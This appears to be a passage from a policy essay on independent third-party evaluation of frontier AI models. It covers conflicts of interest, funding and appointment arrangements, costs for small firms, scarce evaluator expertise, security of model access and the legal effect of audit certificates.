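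*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, has large gaps. In a satirical example, Andy leaves the AI company he founded with his sister and gives her his shares. He then sets up an evaluation organisation with money from a charity belonging to their father, who was asked to invest in the company. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The standard also doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies, and it can't stop developers from using future access to influence evaluators.

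Rules on conflicts of interest should be strictest about pending job offers and invitations to return, because these can depend on what an evaluator reports. A past job may leave her with friends and habits of thought, but it does not depend on her report. An evaluation organisation is also less exposed to pressure if it can do without the developer. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from the research organisation Redwood comments that losing its official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten its existence. A group with other research to do can withstand that loss more easily than a firm that sells only assessments.

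The arrangements differ most in what the public gets to see:

| Arrangement | Who appoints the assurer | Who pays | Who sees the findings | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK assurance market | Client | Client | Client | Whatever the client releases |
| New York City hiring audits | Employer or software seller | Employer or software seller | Whoever ordered the audit | A summary of the results |
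| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Board committee | No publication required |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | METR has said it takes no fee | METR and Anthropic | METR's published results |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Developer, choosing several | Sources that survive a bad report | Evaluators and the board | Findings and evidence, with limited redactions |

In all of these arrangements, the assessed company or another company with an interest in the result chooses the assurer. Even under the evaluators' own letter, the developer chooses, although the first thing the researchers changed in Gujarat was who made that choice.

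### The case against heavy requirements

Opponents of compulsory outside assessment have several serious arguments, one of which is that the cost would fall hardest on small firms. If a thorough assessment cost £2 million, it would add 0.4% to the cost of a £500 million training run but 40% to the costs of a start-up with a £5 million budget. Desai, who favours stronger standards, also warns that smaller firms must be able to afford the process.

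The European think tank interface replies that the cost of assessments is minimal for the few companies that spend millions or billions on training. It adds that small firms are in more danger without assessments, because they build products on large models that nobody independent has validated and usually have to accept the big developers' terms or go without. This is a good argument for putting the heaviest duties on whoever trains the underlying model. Small firms still need to test their own products, but checking a product's answers to a few hundred realistic questions costs far less than assessing a frontier model.

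Expertise is harder to obtain. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very difficult to construct evaluations that measure what assessors want them to, and that people disagree about which risks matter. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a government demanded thousands of audits next year, inexperienced firms would supply most of them. The government might then receive many reports containing very little information, as Gujarat did before the experiment.

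That is a reason to phase requirements in, starting with the systems that could do the most harm. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers that sign generally have to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, but may go without if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, though a developer that doesn't want to be evaluated may not search very hard. Partnership on AI proposes that funders pay to build up assessors, especially in non-profit organisations, which would reduce the scarcity.

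The scarcity of experts also makes independence harder to achieve, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them. A rule that excluded anyone with a past connection would make the remaining evaluators more independent but less able to find problems. A waiting period after leaving a company and a ban on discussing jobs with it during an evaluation would exclude fewer of these experts.

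Outside evaluation also carries security risks. Anyone given deep access could leak a model or have a password stolen, and a published report on a model's weaknesses could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the leading developers, supports rigorous and secure third-party assessments "where appropriate". Evaluators can reduce the risk by working inside the company's own systems, under the same controls as its staff, so that the model never leaves. The letter's signatories accept exceptions for customers' data and temporary redactions for security. The remaining dispute is over who decides that a finding is too sensitive to publish. A developer that decides alone can hide embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones. A regulator or a second evaluator with access to the full report could settle such disagreements.

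The Center for Democracy and Technology also worries that a badly designed system of assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. This is most likely where a certificate brings legal protection, as SB 813 proposed. Suppose a court refused to hear a patient's claim because the diagnostic tool that missed her heart attack had passed an audit. If the auditor would have passed nearly any tool, she would have been better off without the audit. Until governments know how often assurers catch systems that were deliberately damaged to test them, they can let a pass inform buyers without letting it limit what an injured person can claim.
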